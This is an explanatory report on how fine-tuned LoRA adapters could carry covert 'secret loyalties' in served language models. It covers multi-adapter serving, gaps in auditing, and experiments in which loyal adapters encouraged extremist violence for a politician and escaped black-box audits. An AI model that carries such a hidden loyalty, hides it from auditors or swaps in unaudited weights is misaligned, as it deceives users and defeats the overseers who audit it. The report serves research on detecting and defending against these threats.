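# Fine-tuned adapters as swappable carriers of covert AI loyalties

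## What is an adapter, and what would it mean for one to carry a secret loyalty?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Few organisations train such a model from scratch. Most take a general-purpose model, called the base model, and train it a little further on examples of the job they want it to do. This is called fine-tuning. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that stores the result of fine-tuning in a separate file. It changes the base model's behaviour whenever a server applies it, but leaves the base model's own weights unchanged. The served model, which answers a request, is the base model plus any adapter applied to that request.

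Adapters let people store customised models in little space, but they also leave a gap in oversight. An auditor may examine a base model carefully and find nothing wrong. The company that runs it, a customer or an intruder may then apply an adapter that no auditor has seen. If that adapter makes the model secretly work for somebody's benefit, the audit remains accurate for the base model but is a poor guide to the answers people receive. How serious this gap is depends on how much such a small file can change a model's behaviour, and on what it means for a model to be secretly loyal to someone.

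### How LoRA works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common kind of adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed it in *LoRA* (2021) to reduce the storage needed for ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight and so produces a new model as large as the old one. Their example was GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights fill about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred customised copies would take 35 terabytes.

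Inside the model, a layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to give an output h = Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces W with W plus some change, and the change is a matrix as big as W itself. LoRA freezes W and forces the change to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a scale s:

h = (W + sBA)x = Wx + sBAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. The scale s equals α/r, where α is a constant the person training the adapter picks. For example, if α is 32 and r is 16, s is 2. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially matches its base exactly. Training changes only A and B.

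The rank, r, limits what the update can do. Matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into an adjustment to the output. At rank 1, A produces a single number measuring how far the input points in one direction, and B adds one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by that number. At rank 16, the update can respond to at most sixteen independent directions in the input and change the output along at most sixteen. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change, and reported that on GPT-3 a rank of one or two can be enough where the full rank is 12,288.

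A LoRA update needs far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of LoRA weights as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, and uses 4,096 as an example width. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, while a rank-16 update to it needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. The adapter file contains one pair of smaller matrices, A and B, for every matrix its maker chose to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. With rank 4 and two kinds of attention matrix, their GPT-3 adapter was 35 megabytes, and a hundred such adapters plus the base model would take about 354 gigabytes.

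The 0.78% figure measures storage and is a poor guide to how much an adapter can change behaviour. The base model can already identify prominent politicians and write a persuasive paragraph, so an adapter only has to change when the model uses these abilities and in whose favour. For example, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, needed only rank 16 to train a covert preference for one politician into a model.

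The word "adapter" now covers LoRA, but it can have a narrower meaning in early papers. Hu and colleagues used it for a method that inserts small extra layers into the model, and presented LoRA as an alternative. The extra layers must run one after another, which slows the model. On GPT-2, an older and smaller model, a single short input took 19.8 milliseconds without them and between 23.9 and 25.8 with them.

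### Merged and separate adapters

An operator can use a LoRA adapter in two ways. The first is to merge it, which means computing W + sBA once and storing the sum in place of W. The sum has the same shape as W, so the merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model. The operator can later subtract sBA to recover W, then add another adapter's product to switch the model to another task.

The alternative is to keep W and the thin matrices separate in memory, compute Wx and sBAx for each input, and add the results. This takes a little extra arithmetic on every request, but it lets the server choose an adapter for each one. Hu and colleagues noted that this is awkward with merged weights when a batch contains inputs for different tasks. Keeping the adapters separate lets one copy of a base model serve many customers at once.

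Apart from rounding, a model gives the same answers whether the adapter is merged into its weights or kept separate, but the choice affects what an audit can detect. Merging produces a new full-sized set of weights, and anyone who compares it number by number with the audited file will see the difference. There is no longer a small adapter file to examine, though, so the update has to be recovered by subtraction. If the adapter stays separate, the base weights on the server match the audited ones exactly, so a check of only those weights will find no changes, whatever the adapter does.

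### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., ICML 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the research organisation Forethought's summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused this tendency on purpose.

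Secret loyalties vary in what activates them and in what the model then does. Activation ranges from a single trigger fixed by the attacker to the model's own assessment of every situation. The resulting action ranges from one response chosen in advance to whatever the model judges will help the principal.

| Kind of behaviour | When it appears | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | When a set marker appears in the input | One response, chosen in advance |
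| Password-triggered loyalty | When a password appears | Whatever it judges will help the principal |
| Narrow secret loyalty | In one recognisable kind of situation | A limited range of responses that favour the principal |
| Broad secret loyalty | Whenever it judges the moment suitable | Whatever it judges will help the principal |

A backdoor in this sense need not favour anybody, since a vandal could plant one that merely makes a model fail. The deeper difference, which Joe Kwon describes in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), is that the maker of a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour during training, whereas the maker of a broad loyalty gives the model a goal and leaves it to choose its actions. The model must then have some representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise opportunities to act, and judge whether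 acting would risk discovery. Kwon expects this to take more training data than a simple backdoor, though how much more is unknown.

Lamerton and Roger instead use a single spectrum, with fixed-trigger backdoors at one end, full loyalties at the other and narrow loyalties between. Their own models fall in the middle, because they activated for a type of user, recognisable from what the user said, and composed replies to suit the conversation. The spectrum has no obvious place for the password-triggered case, which activates as narrowly as a backdoor but can then adapt its behaviour like a broad loyalty. This case is particularly hard to audit because there is almost nothing to see until someone enters the password.

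*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, ranks the broad ends of both dimensions as the most worrying. It is less clear whether anyone could build such a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker without a trigger, but thought they might acquire both in the near future. The LessWrong essay finds it more plausible that a loyalty can already be trained in as intended, noting that the narrow loyalties built so far did not spill over into unrelated behaviour. That is weak evidence about broad loyalties, which have to hold up in situations their maker never foresaw.

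### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose a furniture retailer trains an adapter so that the assistant on its website recommends the retailer's sofas. The retailer is a principal and the tilt is deliberate, but this is advertising, because the assistant carries the shop's name and customers know it favors the shop. Now suppose the retailer licenses the same adapter to a website that offers independent advice on furnishing a home. The weights and recommendations are the same, but the site's readers, and perhaps its owner, don't know that a retailer is behind them. Kwon and colleagues list operators, auditors and users, and a loyalty can be known to one of these groups and hidden from another. A contract that tells the company hosting the adapter about the tilt does not inform the reader choosing a sofa.

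An adapter may also come to favour its maker by accident. For example, a software firm might train a support adapter on its own help-desk records, in which staff naturally recommended the firm's products. When later asked for a neutral comparison, the adapted model might disparage competing products. The wording in Kwon and colleagues' abstract would cover this case, since it mentions only whose interests the outputs advance and whether anyone has disclosed this. Forethought's wording would exclude it because the bias was not intended. The stricter wording is more useful if "loyalty" is meant to imply any blame, but it is harder to apply because outputs alone cannot show whether a bias was deliberate. That evidence has to come from training data, internal messages and records of who approved what.

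Something close to this has already happened. Kwon and colleagues cite a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4 and the individual was Elon Musk, whose company, xAI, makes it. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. The case would be harder to classify if the software firm discovered the tilt, liked the sales figures and deliberately concealed a bias that began by accident. Read strictly, the definition still excludes this case because it requires the intention to have shaped how the model was made, but an auditor who found the tilt would still have good reason to report it.

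A disclosed political slant is simpler, because if a political party publishes an adapter under its own name, users can take that into account or go elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues put openly documented loyalties, such as instructions in a developer's published specification for its model, in a separate class that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with. The literature disagrees about how to classify undisclosed slant. Banerjee and Aarne treat systematic ideological bias as its own category, giving the example of a hidden tilt towards the Chinese Communist Party, and rank it the least concerning form of subversion because ordinary evaluations detect it fairly easily. But the party is an identifiable organisation, so if somebody planted the tilt on its behalf, it would count as a secret loyalty under Kwon and colleagues' definition, one that is always active,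 narrow in action and undisclosed. Banerjee and Aarne's ranking also assumes that evaluators test the model people use, and testing only the base model would miss a slant in an adapter.

### Why power comes into it

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the gravest version of the concern. Anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep offices running, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems take over enough of that work, such refusals can no longer stop a coup, and the outcome depends on whom the systems serve. The report names three developments that would raise the risk of a coup. Leaders could have an AI workforce openly loyal to them, a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems, or systems could be secretly loyal, like a human spy who appears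 to serve an institution while working for someone else. In the report's central scenario, a chief executive has AI systems build secret loyalty into each new generation of systems, until the armed forces are using them.

All three developments depend on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the report appeared. Open and secret loyalties would also matter only once key institutions such as governments and militaries had deployed such systems, whereas exclusive access could make a coup more likely even without that deployment. Davidson and his co-authors also thought that slipping a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult at the time, because it took so much technical work. Adapters lower that barrier, since training one takes a fraction of the resources and doesn't require access to the closely guarded training run that produces the main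 model. But an adapter affects only the requests to which a server applies it, so a customer's adapter reaches only that customer's users. To subvert a whole workforce of AI systems, someone would need control over what the provider applies to everyone, which is much harder to get.

Adapters also widen the set of people worth suspecting. The LessWrong essay counts about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training systems is included. It treats these small numbers as an advantage for defenders, who can test for loyalty to each candidate in turn. That count assumes an attacker must get inside an AI developer. With adapters, the list must also include customers, contractors who fine-tune on a customer's behalf, and strangers who publish adapters for download. Most of them would have smaller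 aims than a coup, such as steering purchases, softening an analyst's assessment or leaving a flaw in generated code.

### Audits, access and model organisms

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation that aims to identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet stated requirements. What an audit can establish depends heavily on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also fine-tune the model and examine its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while handling an input), and its gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter the output). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities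 the model assigns to each possible next token.

Casper and colleagues describe another kind of access, called outside-the-box access. It covers information about how a developer built and deployed the system, including source code, training data, internal test results and deployment details. This access matters for adapters because the list of adapters that a provider applies, and to whom, is a deployment detail. An auditor who had all of the base model's weights and nothing else could not tell from them that any adapters existed.

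Casper and colleagues observe that black-box access also hides a system's components, so an auditor cannot, for instance, study a model separately from the filters around it. An adapter is another such component. They add that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, which makes black-box testing unreliable for finding backdoors. Yet according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access to the leading systems, and only at the developer's discretion.

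Auditors also cannot tell how often a method misses a hidden loyalty unless they already know what is there to find. Researchers therefore test detection methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*, covering 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess when asked. An automated investigator questions each model and then submits ten guesses at what the behaviour is.

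Success on such a test generalises most safely to models made in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit when they had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from example conversations. Stronger training against confession made auditing harder still. A real attacker could choose whichever combination of methods is hardest to audit.

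## How does one server switch adapters between customers and requests?

In multi-adapter serving, a server keeps one copy of the base model in graphics processor (GPU) memory and applies a different adapter to each request. This is possible because the adapters are kept separate from the base model. A server could therefore apply an unaudited adapter to one customer's requests while everyone else on the same machine receives answers from the audited model.

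### From a model name to a set of weights

A request to a model server contains some text and the name of a model. On a multi-adapter server, the name may refer to the base model or to an adapter. Ray is an open-source system that runs models across many machines, and its *Multi-LoRA deployment* documentation gives the format for naming an adapter as the base model's name, a colon and the adapter's name. The adapter's name is also the name of its folder in cloud storage. People who use a chatbot on a company's website rarely see the model name, because the website's software fills it in.

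The server then must find the adapter's weights, which may be in GPU memory, in the machine's main memory, on its disk or in a remote store. Ray first looks for a copy of the server that already holds the adapter and has spare capacity. If all of those are busy, it sends the request to a less busy copy, which loads the adapter. Each copy keeps a limited number of adapters and discards the least recently used when it needs room. An adapter that is on several machines can therefore be gone from all of them within hours, without anyone having decided to remove it.

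Loading an adapter is quick enough that operators have little reason to avoid it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) report in *Punica* that copying an adapter from main memory to the GPU takes about 2 milliseconds, while generating one more token for each request in progress takes roughly 30. Their system starts the copy when a request arrives, keeps processing other requests on the GPU, and adds the new request at the next step. Downloading an adapter from a remote store takes longer, but only the first request has to wait for it.

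### Three requests in one batch

A GPU is most efficient when it does many similar calculations at once, so a server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. Chen and colleagues found that a GPU needed 11 milliseconds to produce the next token for a single short request and only 13 for a batch of thirty-two. Earlier serving systems could batch requests only if they were all for the same model, so requests for different adapters had to take turns, even though the adapted models shared nearly all their weights.

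Suppose three requests arrive together. A student sends a question to the plain base model (request 1), a bank's customer uses an assistant that runs on the bank's adapter (request 2), and a nurse uses one that runs on a clinic's adapter (request 3). At a weight matrix W that both adapters modify, the server has three inputs and needs three outputs:

h₁ = Wx₁

h₂ = Wx₂ + s₂B₂A₂x₂

h₃ = Wx₃ + s₃B₃A₃x₃

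Every line contains W times an input. The server puts the three inputs side by side as the columns of one matrix and multiplies that matrix by W in a single operation:

W[x₁ x₂ x₃] = [Wx₁ Wx₂ Wx₃]

The server then computes the bank's update from the bank's two thin matrices and adds it to the second column, and does the same with the clinic's matrices for the third. The student's column stays as it is. The requests share the large multiplication by W, and each update adds little computation because its matrices are so thin. The server repeats this at every adapted matrix in every layer, always using the same adapter for the same request.

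Suppose W doubles the first number of an input and keeps the second, both scales are 1, and all three requests have the input (1, 1). The base model's output is (2, 1). The bank's A picks out the first number of the input, 1, and its B adds (0, 3) for each unit of A's result, so the bank's customer gets (2, 4). The clinic's A subtracts the second number from the first and gets 0, so the clinic's adapter adds nothing and the nurse gets (2, 1), the same as the student. If the nurse's input is (2, 1) instead, the clinic's A gives 1. If the clinic's B adds (5, 5) for each unit, the output is then (9, 6), compared with (4, 1) from the base model alone. Real adapters act in many layers and seldom add exactly nothing, but an adapter can still be on for every request and noticeably change the output for only a few.

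Chen and colleagues wrote a GPU routine that gathers the right A and B for each input and computes all the individual updates together. On a model with 70 billion weights, their system produced 441 to 446 tokens a second however the requests were spread across adapters. The serving program vLLM, which did not support adapters at the time, produced 21 to 25 when it had to treat each adapter as a separate model. The comparison favored vLLM, because its runs included neither the adapters' arithmetic nor the overhead of switching between adapters.

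*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addresses the memory problem by keeping every adapter in main memory and copying to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. It predicts from the queue which adapters the next batch will need. The size of main memory then limits the number of adapters, and a single GPU can serve thousands. According to *ELORA* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), vLLM has since adopted Punica's routine, and SGLang, another widely used serving program, has adopted S-LoRA's.

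Servers also keep each adapter's results separate in the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for text it has already read. Shi and colleagues explain that each adapter needs its own cached copy because it changes those results. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, a guide to the company's Dynamo serving software, describes mixing the adapter's name into the label of each cached block, so that the server never reuses one adapter's results for another. This separation protects customers from each other's adapters, but it also means that an auditor who questioned the plain base model on the same machine, in the same batch as the bank's customer, would find no trace of the bank's adapter in the answers.

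Response time would reveal little either. Chen and colleagues filled their test adapters with random numbers because weight values do not affect speed. Rank does, however, and in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that a rank-128 adapter took 2.7 times as long as a rank-8 one to process a 2,000-token prompt. An unexpected slowdown could hint at a large adapter, but an adapter with a covert loyalty would run as fast as an ordinary one of the same rank.

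### How vLLM loads, replaces and lists adapters

vLLM is open-source, and its documentation shows how much freedom an operator has. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the simplest method is to give the server a list of adapters at start-up, with a name and a location for each. Callers then ask for an adapter as they would for any other model. A fixed list is easy to oversee, because changing it means restarting the server. NVIDIA's NIM, a packaged model server, has a similar static mode, in which NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning with LoRA* tells operators to restart after adding, removing or updating an adapter.

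An operator can also turn on a setting that lets an administrator's program load or remove adapters through API calls while the server continues to handle other requests.

With the same setting on, vLLM can automatically fetch an adapter that a request names but the server has not loaded. A plug-in looks for it in a chosen local folder or in an approved list of repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Operators can write plug-ins for other sources, and the documentation includes an example for Amazon's cloud storage. If the plug-in finds the adapter, vLLM loads it, answers the request and keeps the adapter for later requests. No administrator has to do anything at that moment, so whoever can put files in the folder or repository controls what customers' requests load.

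vLLM can also replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name. The feature serves reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, in which a new version of the adapter may be ready every few minutes and the server must use it without stopping. For an overseer, it means that two requests naming the same adapter on the same day may have gone to different weights. A log that recorded only names would show no change.

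The model name in a request may also leave out an adapter that the server applies. Some models that accept sound or images, such as IBM's Granite Speech, come with adapters they need for those inputs. vLLM lets an operator apply such an adapter by default, for example whenever a request contains audio, so a caller who asks for the base model gets the base model plus an adapter. The feature is meant for convenience, but it shows that the operator's server configuration can determine the adapter as much as the caller's request does.

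vLLM's list of available models includes two lineage fields for each adapter. The "parent" field names the base model, and the "root" field gives the location of the adapter's files. These fields are useful for bookkeeping but are weak evidence of an adapter's origin. The root records only a location, so replacing the files there leaves the entry unchanged. vLLM also still accepts an older way of listing adapters at start-up that leaves the base model unspecified. For one mixed-format setup, according to the documentation, vLLM does not check the caller's description of how an adapter's weights are laid out, and a wrong description produces garbage without an error at loading time.

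vLLM's developers are open about the danger of changing adapters at run time. Their documentation warns against using the feature in production except in an "isolated, fully trusted environment". vLLM's earlier documentation gave a reason, that users might take part in managing adapters. The security guide explains how that could happen: vLLM protects the calls that load and remove adapters with the same key as ordinary questions. Unless the operator adds another barrier, anyone entitled to use the model is then also entitled to change what it runs. vLLM's developers accordingly tell operators not to rely on the key alone.

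Software built for production still uses the feature. *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide for AIBrix, which manages vLLM servers, lists the run-time setting as a prerequisite. This is compatible with limiting the feature to trusted environments if the whole cluster counts as one, but then everyone with access to the cluster has to be trustworthy. NVIDIA's Dynamo is stricter. It puts the loading calls on a separate port from customers' requests, and NVIDIA tells operators to keep that port on a trusted administrative network.

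### Who serves adapters this way

The best evidence about commercial practice comes from Jaiswal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, who analysed a week of records from October 2025 at an unnamed "Company X". The company had over a thousand adapters in production, supporting hundreds of products, and popular base models had hundreds of adapters each. For one base model in one region, the five busiest adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and each of the rest received well under 1%. The company had fine-tuned models on customers' data and kept them in particular regions because of rules about where that data could go.

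The same paper shows why companies keep only a changing subset of adapters on each server. A model with 200 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes in compressed form, and each adapter for it takes up about 2 gigabytes, so keeping five hundred adapters on every server would fill a terabyte of memory on each. Jaiswal and colleagues add that the few busiest adapters could justify dedicated servers with the adapter merged into the model, so a single provider may use both methods at once.

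A business can also easily buy an adapter without owning a GPU. According to *ALTO* (2026), a paper on training many adapters efficiently, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI all sell managed LoRA fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, also lists Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab service for fine-tuning openly available models. The availability of these services doesn't show how each provider serves adapters, since a provider could merge an adapter into the base model before use.

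Apple has used adapters on people's own devices. Apple (2025) reported that adapters on top of a base model powered its Apple Intelligence features, such as summaries. Apple also compressed its models heavily, to 2 bits per weight on devices, and trained adapters to recover the lost quality. For its server model, it moved the most important components of certain weight matrices into the adapter, then compressed what remained. An auditor who removed that adapter to examine the base model alone would be testing a damaged version of the product.

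Apple also used to let outside developers train their own rank-32 adapters for the roughly 3-billion-weight model on its devices. In June 2026, an Apple employee said in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that the company no longer supported adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. In *Adapter Problem*, Apple staff gave the same answer and suggested that developers use the built-in models or supply their own. Apple still uses adapters with its cloud image model for some photo-editing features.

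The public supply of LoRAs is far larger. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. For Meta's popular Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct base model, 958 remained after the researchers removed those with missing licences, unusual formats or faulty weights.

Many public adapters are not what their labels suggest. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters to see whether each declared exactly the model in question as its base and whether its update was large enough to have any real effect. Only 7.5% passed both checks. Of those that would load, 66% failed the base model check. One "code" adapter changed the weights so little that the adapted model was indistinguishable from its base. These failures are signs of carelessness, and Aharon and colleagues point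 out that an adapter with a backdoor could pass both checks. But when most adapters in a public store fail such basic tests, their labels give a buyer little help.

### Who could attach an adapter

The person who makes an adapter may not be the person who attaches it. Someone who publishes an adapter on a public site cannot affect a server unless its operator loads the adapter or has set the server to fetch from that repository. The table lists the people who could bring an adapter into use and the records that an ordinary installation could keep.

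| Who | Access they need | Record it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Control of the files it releases or the servers it runs | Training runs, release approvals, the released files |
| Host that runs the server | The server's settings, its adapter store or its loading calls | Start-up settings, server logs and storage history, all in the host's own hands |
| Business customer | A fine-tuning account, or permission to upload an adapter | The account, the training job, the bill and the stored file |
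| Contractor working for the customer | The customer's training data or account, or the task of delivering a finished adapter | The contract, the delivered file and the login that uploaded it |
| Intruder | Write access to the adapter store, or stolen credentials that permit loading | Access logs, a changed file, a loading event that nobody on the staff can explain |

The customer and the contractor need no special access, because a fine-tuning service turns their data into an adapter. The host may know only that a paying customer trained something. The contractor is harder to supervise, since the customer may receive a finished file and never see the training examples. A customer that tests the adapter only on the job it ordered would not notice a preference that appears in other conversations.

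The access an intruder needs to install an adapter depends on how the operator has set up the server. NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, the guide to an older version of NIM, describes a mode in which the server checks a folder at set intervals and adds any new adapter it finds. In that mode, anyone who can write to the folder can install an adapter, even without rights over the server itself. In the current static mode, an adapter added to the folder can't load until the server restarts.

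While developers could still ship adapters for Apple's devices, Apple required the account holder of a developer membership to request an entitlement before using one in an app, though not for training or local tests. The rule tied each deployment to a named party but did not require anyone to inspect the adapter.

### The adapter as a hiding place

The main attraction of an adapter for someone who wants to hide a loyalty is that it can target particular customers. A change to the base model would affect everyone who used it, including auditors, journalists and rival companies. With an adapter, a principal interested in one ministry or one bank could leave everyone else's answers unchanged, so fewer people could notice. Judging by Company X's records, such an adapter would not stand out for its low traffic either, since nearly all of that company's adapters handled a small share of requests.

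An operator who allows run-time changes can also load an adapter for a week of contract negotiations and remove it afterwards without restarting the server. An investigator who questioned the server a month later would be talking to a different served model from the one that gave the suspicious answers.

Operators can cap the rank of the adapters a server accepts, but this is hardly an obstacle to a covertly loyal adapter. The example settings in vLLM's and Ray's documentation allow ranks of 64 and 32, and Lamerton and Roger needed only rank 16 for their covertly partisan model.

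An adapter is a small, separate file, so an investigator who obtains it has the whole change in isolation and can run the base model with and without it. Investigators can't make that comparison when a loyalty was trained into the base model from the start, because nobody has a clean version. Swapping also creates more copies of an adapter. Dynamo keeps downloaded adapters in a folder on the machine, and a busy adapter may be on several machines, so removing it from one server's memory does not necessarily remove it from every disk.

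A server has to load an adapter into memory before using it, and a log of each load gives investigators a starting point if it records the time, the adapter's name and a fingerprint of the file. The name alone may not be enough, because vLLM's replacement feature can change the weights behind it. The log's usefulness also depends on who can edit it.

The most underrated difficulty may be that an adapter depends on one exact version of its base model. Each adapter for Apple's devices worked with a single model version, and developers had to train a new one whenever Apple updated the model. On less strict systems, an adapter may load onto the wrong version and misbehave. Aharon and colleagues found one trained on Llama 3 but listed for Llama 3.1, which changed the newer model's behaviour in meaningless ways. When they merged it with other adapters, it accounted for essentially all of a 12-point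 difference in a mathematics test score. Nobody has shown how a hidden loyalty fares under such a mismatch. But unless a principal needed the loyalty only briefly, such as for a single week, they would have to expect the provider's updates to disrupt it, and then retrain the adapter, deliver a new file and create a new set of records each time.

These drawbacks mainly affect outsiders. A contractor who delivers a loyal adapter leaves the evidence in somebody else's storage, tied to a payment and a login, and can't control when the base model changes. An intruder can be caught if someone compares the list of loaded adapters with the list of approved ones. The host holds the file, writes the logs and decides when to update the base model. It could also pursue the same end by adding a hidden instruction to every prompt, which would be cheaper and need no training. But a user may coax the model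 into repeating that instruction, a risk the host avoids with an adapter because it contains no text to repeat.

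## Has anyone put a secret loyalty into an adapter, and did auditors find it?

Lamerton and Roger made several adapters designed to favour a principal in certain conversations and otherwise leave the model's answers alone. The loyalty appeared in most of those conversations. Auditors using common questioning techniques almost never found it unless they already knew who the principal was.

### How the loyal models behaved

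Lamerton and Roger trained rank-16 adapters for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's openly available model family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each adapter was trained to favour one politician, whom their paper does not name. The activation condition required the user to hold extreme views, intend to act on them, and have in mind an act that would help this politician. The model then encouraged the user to go ahead, even with violence, and offered practical help. In all other conversations it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant. For example, it suggested lawful campaigning to a merely frustrated supporter and refused to help an extremist who backed somebody else.

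Few real principals would want this loyalty, since one leaked conversation could disgrace them. But it suits an experiment because a reader can easily tell whether a reply shows it.

Lamerton and Roger tested the models on conversations held out of training, using another language model to judge whether the loyalty appeared. At each model size, it appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition. They checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 45. The other five were false positives, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

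The adapters were also selective about which politician they favoured. The training data included "negative" examples, which resembled the activating conversations but showed the model behaving normally. The models trained with them produced at most one loyal reply for the wrong politician. It is less clear how selective the models were about the activating condition. An early write-up of the project put this selectivity at 73% to 85% for these three models, while later versions, trained on diluted data, behaved normally in at least 98.5% of the conversations that did not meet the condition.

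Lamerton and Roger trained a fourth model, again with 7 billion weights, without the negative examples, and it was much less selective. It activated in 77% of the conversations where it was meant to, but also in 39 of 100 where the extremist opposed the politician and in 19 of 100 about a different politician. It activated more often for politicians who resembled the intended one: in 9 of 17 conversations about a politician from a similar political camp, but in none of 11 about the most distant one. Without negative examples, the training had produced something closer to loyalty to a type of politician than to one person. An auditor who asked about the wrong politician might therefore still have noticed something odd.

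In ordinary chats, the adapted models hardly differed from their bases. Lamerton and Roger measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. They found less than 0.006 nats per token for all four models. For comparison, if only two words could come next, and one model gave each a 50% chance while another gave them 55% and 45%, the divergence would be about 0.005, a difference nobody would notice from reading a transcript.

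### What the auditors tried

Lamerton and Roger ran every audit at five levels of prior knowledge, because what an auditor can find depends on what they already suspect. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the highest, the auditor knew the politician and the activation condition and only had to confirm them.

At each level they tried five fixed ("static") techniques. One was to ask the model directly about its loyalties. In two others, they wrote the start of the model's reply and let it continue, either as an ordinary answer or as if in private notes. Another dropped the chat format, so the model continued a piece of text. In the last, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They made 30 attempts with each technique per model and level.

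| What the auditor knew | Detection rate for each loyal model, all techniques together | Best single technique on any model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activation condition | 3% to 6% | 17% |
| Both | 5% to 17% | 33% |

The three rows of zeros cover 1,800 attempts across the four models. Knowing the condition did not help, but knowing the politician helped somewhat, perhaps because a name gives the model something specific to continue from. Even then, the best result was five successes in thirty (17%), from asking one model direct questions.

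These figures depend on a strict definition of success. Models under pressure often invent hidden objectives that nobody trained into them, so Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it named the politician, the condition and the behaviour. They also reviewed by hand all 106 answers that the judge flagged and kept 71. This was sensible, because an auditor who believed every confession would wrongly flag models that had no secret loyalty. But it means the static techniques mostly tested whether a model would describe its loyalty, and a model trained on examples of a behaviour may be unable to describe it.

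The other method was Petri, an automated auditing agent from the AI company Anthropic. Petri plays the user in a long conversation, changing its approach as it goes, and a judge then scores the transcript for concerning behavior. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 conversations per model at each level and compared the scores with those of the untrained Qwen models. The loyal and untrained models were largely indistinguishable at the first four levels, and their scores diverged only when Petri knew both the politician and the condition.

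The transcripts gave little help in identifying the loyal models. With full knowledge, Petri drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B and 40% with the 32B. But the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations. It had no loyalty to the politician, but went along with extreme requests more often than a larger model would. An auditor who saw only those transcripts, with no baseline for comparison, could easily have flagged the wrong model.

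An auditor who suspects a particular principal can do better by repeating the tests with other names and comparing the results. Lamerton and Roger reran Petri on the loyal 7B model with four other politicians in place of the real principal, and the real one stood out on three of the four scores they used. The static techniques also had a higher detection rate for the real principal (18%) than for the others (4% to 8%). In principle an auditor could test every plausible principal under every plausible condition this way, but the number of conversations required makes this difficult. Testing just the 25 or so high-priority principals on the LessWrong essay's list under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pairing, would mean running and scoring 50,000 conversations for one adapter.

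### Diluted training data

The first four models learned from data made for the purpose. An attacker might instead slip a few examples into somebody else's training set, so Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyal conversations into WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The loyal ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the conversations in the mixture.

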